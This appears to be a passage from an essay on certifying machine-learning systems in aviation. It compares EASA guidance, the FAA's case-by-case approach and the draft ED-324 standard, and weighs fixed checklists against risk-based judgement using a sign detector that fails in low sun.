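Adjusting the objectives can spare developers real work, as it did for Luettig and colleagues with the level D version of their device-identification system.

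Other parts of Issue 02 set fixed limits. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only where no item in the machine-learnt component needs level A or B, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. It also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside the component. This appears to conflict with the level C sign reader, which relies on its architecture to justify developing each network only to level D. Under Issue 02, the networks would probably need level C themselves.

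The safety risk mitigation block comes closest to the risk-based approach. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective for AI assurance and human factors, and that they may then have to address the remaining risk in another way. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects additional safety measures when nobody can fully understand a model's internal logic.

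This lets a developer compensate for an unmet objective, but it doesn't loosen the safety target. The block also addresses only gaps in compliance, so if the developer of the sign detector had met every objective, the low-sun flaw would have to come up in the safety assessment instead. A good assessor would find it if the safety team received the test results sorted by sun position.

More recently, EASA has emphasised questions more than lists. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says its themes are most useful when considered together, "rather than as separate checklists". It suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should not be used for. These questions would give a developer who knows about low sun an obvious place to disclose it.

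The paper applies the same idea to AI tools used on the ground. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk posed by its errors.

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which considerably widens the technical scope. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August, but the document is still proposed guidance.

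EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. It plans to extend the framework to other areas of aviation later. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA classifies systems by their authority and also uses safety impact to adjust the assurance requirements.

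In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. For now, EASA can apply its guidance to a particular aircraft project through special conditions and documents called Certification Review Items.

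### American practice, case by case

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles and plans instead of a list of AI objectives. The FAA wants developers to use existing aviation requirements and methods except where these prove inadequate. The main rules for aircraft systems already describe results, requiring that a system perform its intended function and not introduce an unacceptable hazard.

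The FAA's definition of safety assurance is close to the risk-based approach, since it refers to the activities and records that provide sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in operation, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. The FAA acknowledges that this flexibility creates uncertainty about which methods it will accept, which is a barrier to bringing products to market.

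When existing methods don't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on one for the project and record it in an *Issue Paper*. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function so that both sides could focus on the new kinds of evidence. It submitted a description of the network, its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA approved an Issue Paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance, without relaxing the assurance requirements.

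In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data
- **Behaviour:** what it does inside and outside its ODD
- **Expected error:** the statistical error when it is used for prediction
- **Confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is
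- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover the valid range of inputs

This is also a list, but its entries describe the finished model rather than the steps that produced it. The low-sun flaw could come up under behaviour, expected error or data completeness. It could also go undetected under all six entries if the applicant reports a single average error and describes the valid inputs only by distance, speed and weather.

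Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European strategy "standards first" and the American one "applications first". The two differ more in the order of work than in the choice between checklists and risk. EASA publishes general objectives early but adjusts them to the risk, while the FAA negotiates individual projects under rules that apply to everyone.

### The draft standard ED-324

A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and SAE International, its American counterpart, has worked on a common standard since 2019. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the European and American authorities both accept it, applicants could use the same evidence for both, as they already can for software under DO-178C.

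The standard's publication date has slipped. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are not due until mid-2027, so early users may have the objectives some months before the explanations.

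The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is mainly worried about timing, since it wants to use the standard in its rulemaking. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the model installed on the aircraft.

The FAA has a point, since a developer could document every image, label and training run properly and still produce a detector that fails in low sun. But evidence about the finished model is only as reliable as the data used to produce it, so an authority also has to check the process, for instance to confirm that the developer kept the test images out of training.

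### The case for fixed objectives

Fixed objectives treat applicants equally, because two companies with the same kind of function at the same level must meet the same objectives, regardless of how well their engineers argue their case. Fixed objectives also make costs easier to predict. A company that wants to move its sign reader from level D to level C can identify the added objectives, estimate the work for each, and decide whether the product is worth developing before it trains a network.

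An auditor can check compliance with a list years later without having attended the discussions. For example, the developers of the level C sign reader tagged every image with the data requirements it meets, and their software counts the images for each requirement. An auditor can see immediately that only 48 of the 552 images show snow. However, the dataset only has to contain snow to meet the requirement, so one image would have been enough.

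Aviation's safety record is also an argument for objectives-based standards. In its roadmap, the FAA credits this record to clear responsibilities, disciplined engineering, thorough testing and analysis, and management of risks in service. Objectives-based standards support several of these practices and make it harder for a confident developer to skip a step that seems unnecessary. The record is weaker evidence for learned models because the industry achieved it with programs that engineers could read and trace to requirements.

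A shared list also has commercial benefits. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without a common process, developers would have to repeat certification work for each authority, and the cost could keep machine learning off aircraft. Aircraft could then lack functions that might make flying safer, such as obstacle detection.

### Compliance with a known weakness

The main objection to a fixed list is that developers can comply with it and still leave a known weakness in place. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study of a network that recognises vehicles from surveillance aircraft. The network met its requirements for the main performance measures, but the team found that it performed worse with image noise and changing surroundings, and that unusual lighting in some images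 could make it less reliable. Their records did not always include the lighting or weather. At level D, their process allows flexibility about such limitations in the data.

Leaving a problem unfixed may be the right decision for an advisory system, but that depends on how often the problem occurs as well as on the system's assurance level. The developer can leave a problem with unusual lighting if it affects one image in a million, but the crew should at least know about it if it affects every flight at sunset.

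Checklists can also take effort away from safety work. For example, photographing signs at sunset would reveal more about a network that recognises them than measuring the statement coverage of its code. Revising a checklist is slow, as the seven years of work on ED-324 show, so developers may have to meet an objective long after engineers have recognised that it is unhelpful.

Defenders of checklists can reply that no checklist is supposed to replace the safety assessment, and that an authority can always raise further questions. This is a good answer as long as someone connects the checklist to the assessment. In the level D sign reader study, the compliance analysis was complete even though there had been no formal safety assessment.

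### Objections to risk-based judgement

Critics of the risk-based approach say that its numbers are too weak to support decisions. Sridhar and colleagues' method is an example of this problem. They score four processes (development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management) from 0 to 100 and take a weighted average, where 80 to 90 means "strong assurance" and below 60 means "insufficient".

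Suppose verification scores 55 because the network fails in low sun, and the other three score 95. With equal weights, the total is:

(55 + 95 + 95 + 95) / 4 = 85

The system gets "strong assurance" because its developers kept good records. Doubling the weight of verification lowers the total only to 79, or "moderate assurance". A risk estimate for low sun would at least keep the flaw separate, so good configuration management could not offset it.

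When the numbers behind a risk estimate are weak, decisions should be cautious, and engineers can work with ranges or pessimistic values. Checklists contain weak numbers too. The 95 per cent requirement for the sign reader was arbitrary, and it looks more objective than a risk estimate mainly because nobody has to defend it again at each approval.

The risk-based approach's dependence on expertise is harder to address. To judge whether the low-sun argument is sound, an assessor needs to understand cameras, statistics and airport operations. The FAA lists the readiness of its workforce as one of five areas for further work, and EASA suggests that authorities form groups with expertise in safety, data, operations and human factors. Small authorities may not have enough specialists.

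Assessing learned models against fixed objectives still requires experts. EASA's objectives include quantifying how well a model generalises and showing that the data suit the operational design domain. An assessor without statistical training can confirm that documents on both subjects exist, but not that their conclusions are right. Authorities can share the work by accepting one another's findings, as the safety agreement between the United States and the European Union already allows in other areas.

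Risk-based judgement also leaves room for negotiation, and developers have a strong interest in the result. Suppose the detector misses every sign with low sun behind it, and an operator uses 200 airports with equal numbers of signs. Low sun is behind 1 sign in 50 at one airport and 1 in 20,000 at each of the others. Averaged over all 200, the detector misses about 1.5 signs in 10,000 and meets the target of 2, but at the worst airport it misses 100 times as many as the target allows. The developer could therefore meet the target by choosing a convenient average, without changing the detector.

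Authorities can prevent this by deciding before the tests how to group airports and conditions and which results would lead to rejection. They can also publish more of their decisions. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend more detailed policy papers for common uses, so that applicants know what to expect. A published decision on low sun would give the next applicant and assessor the same starting point. Enough published decisions would form a new checklist, but one based on problems developers had met.

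### Combining the two

A combination can use a list for work that every project needs and risk analysis for what the list leaves open. It might have these rules:

1. Some objectives apply to every project, such as keeping test data separate and showing that the installed model matches the trained one.
2. The developer and the authority agree on targets and on how to group conditions before the final tests.
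3. Every known shortfall gets its own risk decision, even if the developer has met all the objectives.
4. A developer may compensate for an unmet objective only with a measure that addresses the same danger, and must provide evidence that it works.

Under these rules, the sign detector could meet all its objectives and still not be approved for use in low sun. The developer would report the finding and calculate that it exceeds the target by a factor of 100. The aircraft could then switch the detector off automatically when the sun is low. If the developer later retrained the network and wanted to lift this limit, the evidence needed would already be on record.

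The fourth rule would also clarify the argument for the level C sign reader. Coverage analysis can reveal a missing requirement, such as one for low sun, but two networks built to the same requirements can't, so the developer would also need another way to find such gaps, such as tests at new airports or a review of the requirements by people who did not write them. The two networks could still count as protection against errors that only one of them makes.

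The risk-based approach keeps most of the equal treatment and auditability of a fixed checklist, but it is less predictable because nobody can estimate the cost of a shortfall before finding it. Developers already face some of that cost if a flaw appears after approval, when it is more expensive to correct.

The third rule could also become a paperwork exercise. If developers have to analyse every misread image, they may report fewer findings or describe them too broadly to be meaningful. At level D, a short entry giving the condition, its estimated frequency, its effect and the decision should usually be enough. At level C, the estimated frequency would need to be supported by data, and someone outside the development team should check the decision.

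EASA's current guidance already includes much of this combination: a safety assessment for every application, objectives that vary with risk, and a way to compensate for objectives that a developer can't fully meet. The FAA's case-by-case practice is better suited to unusual findings, but each agreement starts with a single applicant. Neither authority has a general method for levels A and B. At those levels, a combination would have the gaps of both approaches, because there is no agreed list to start from and the failure rates are too low to estimate by testing.
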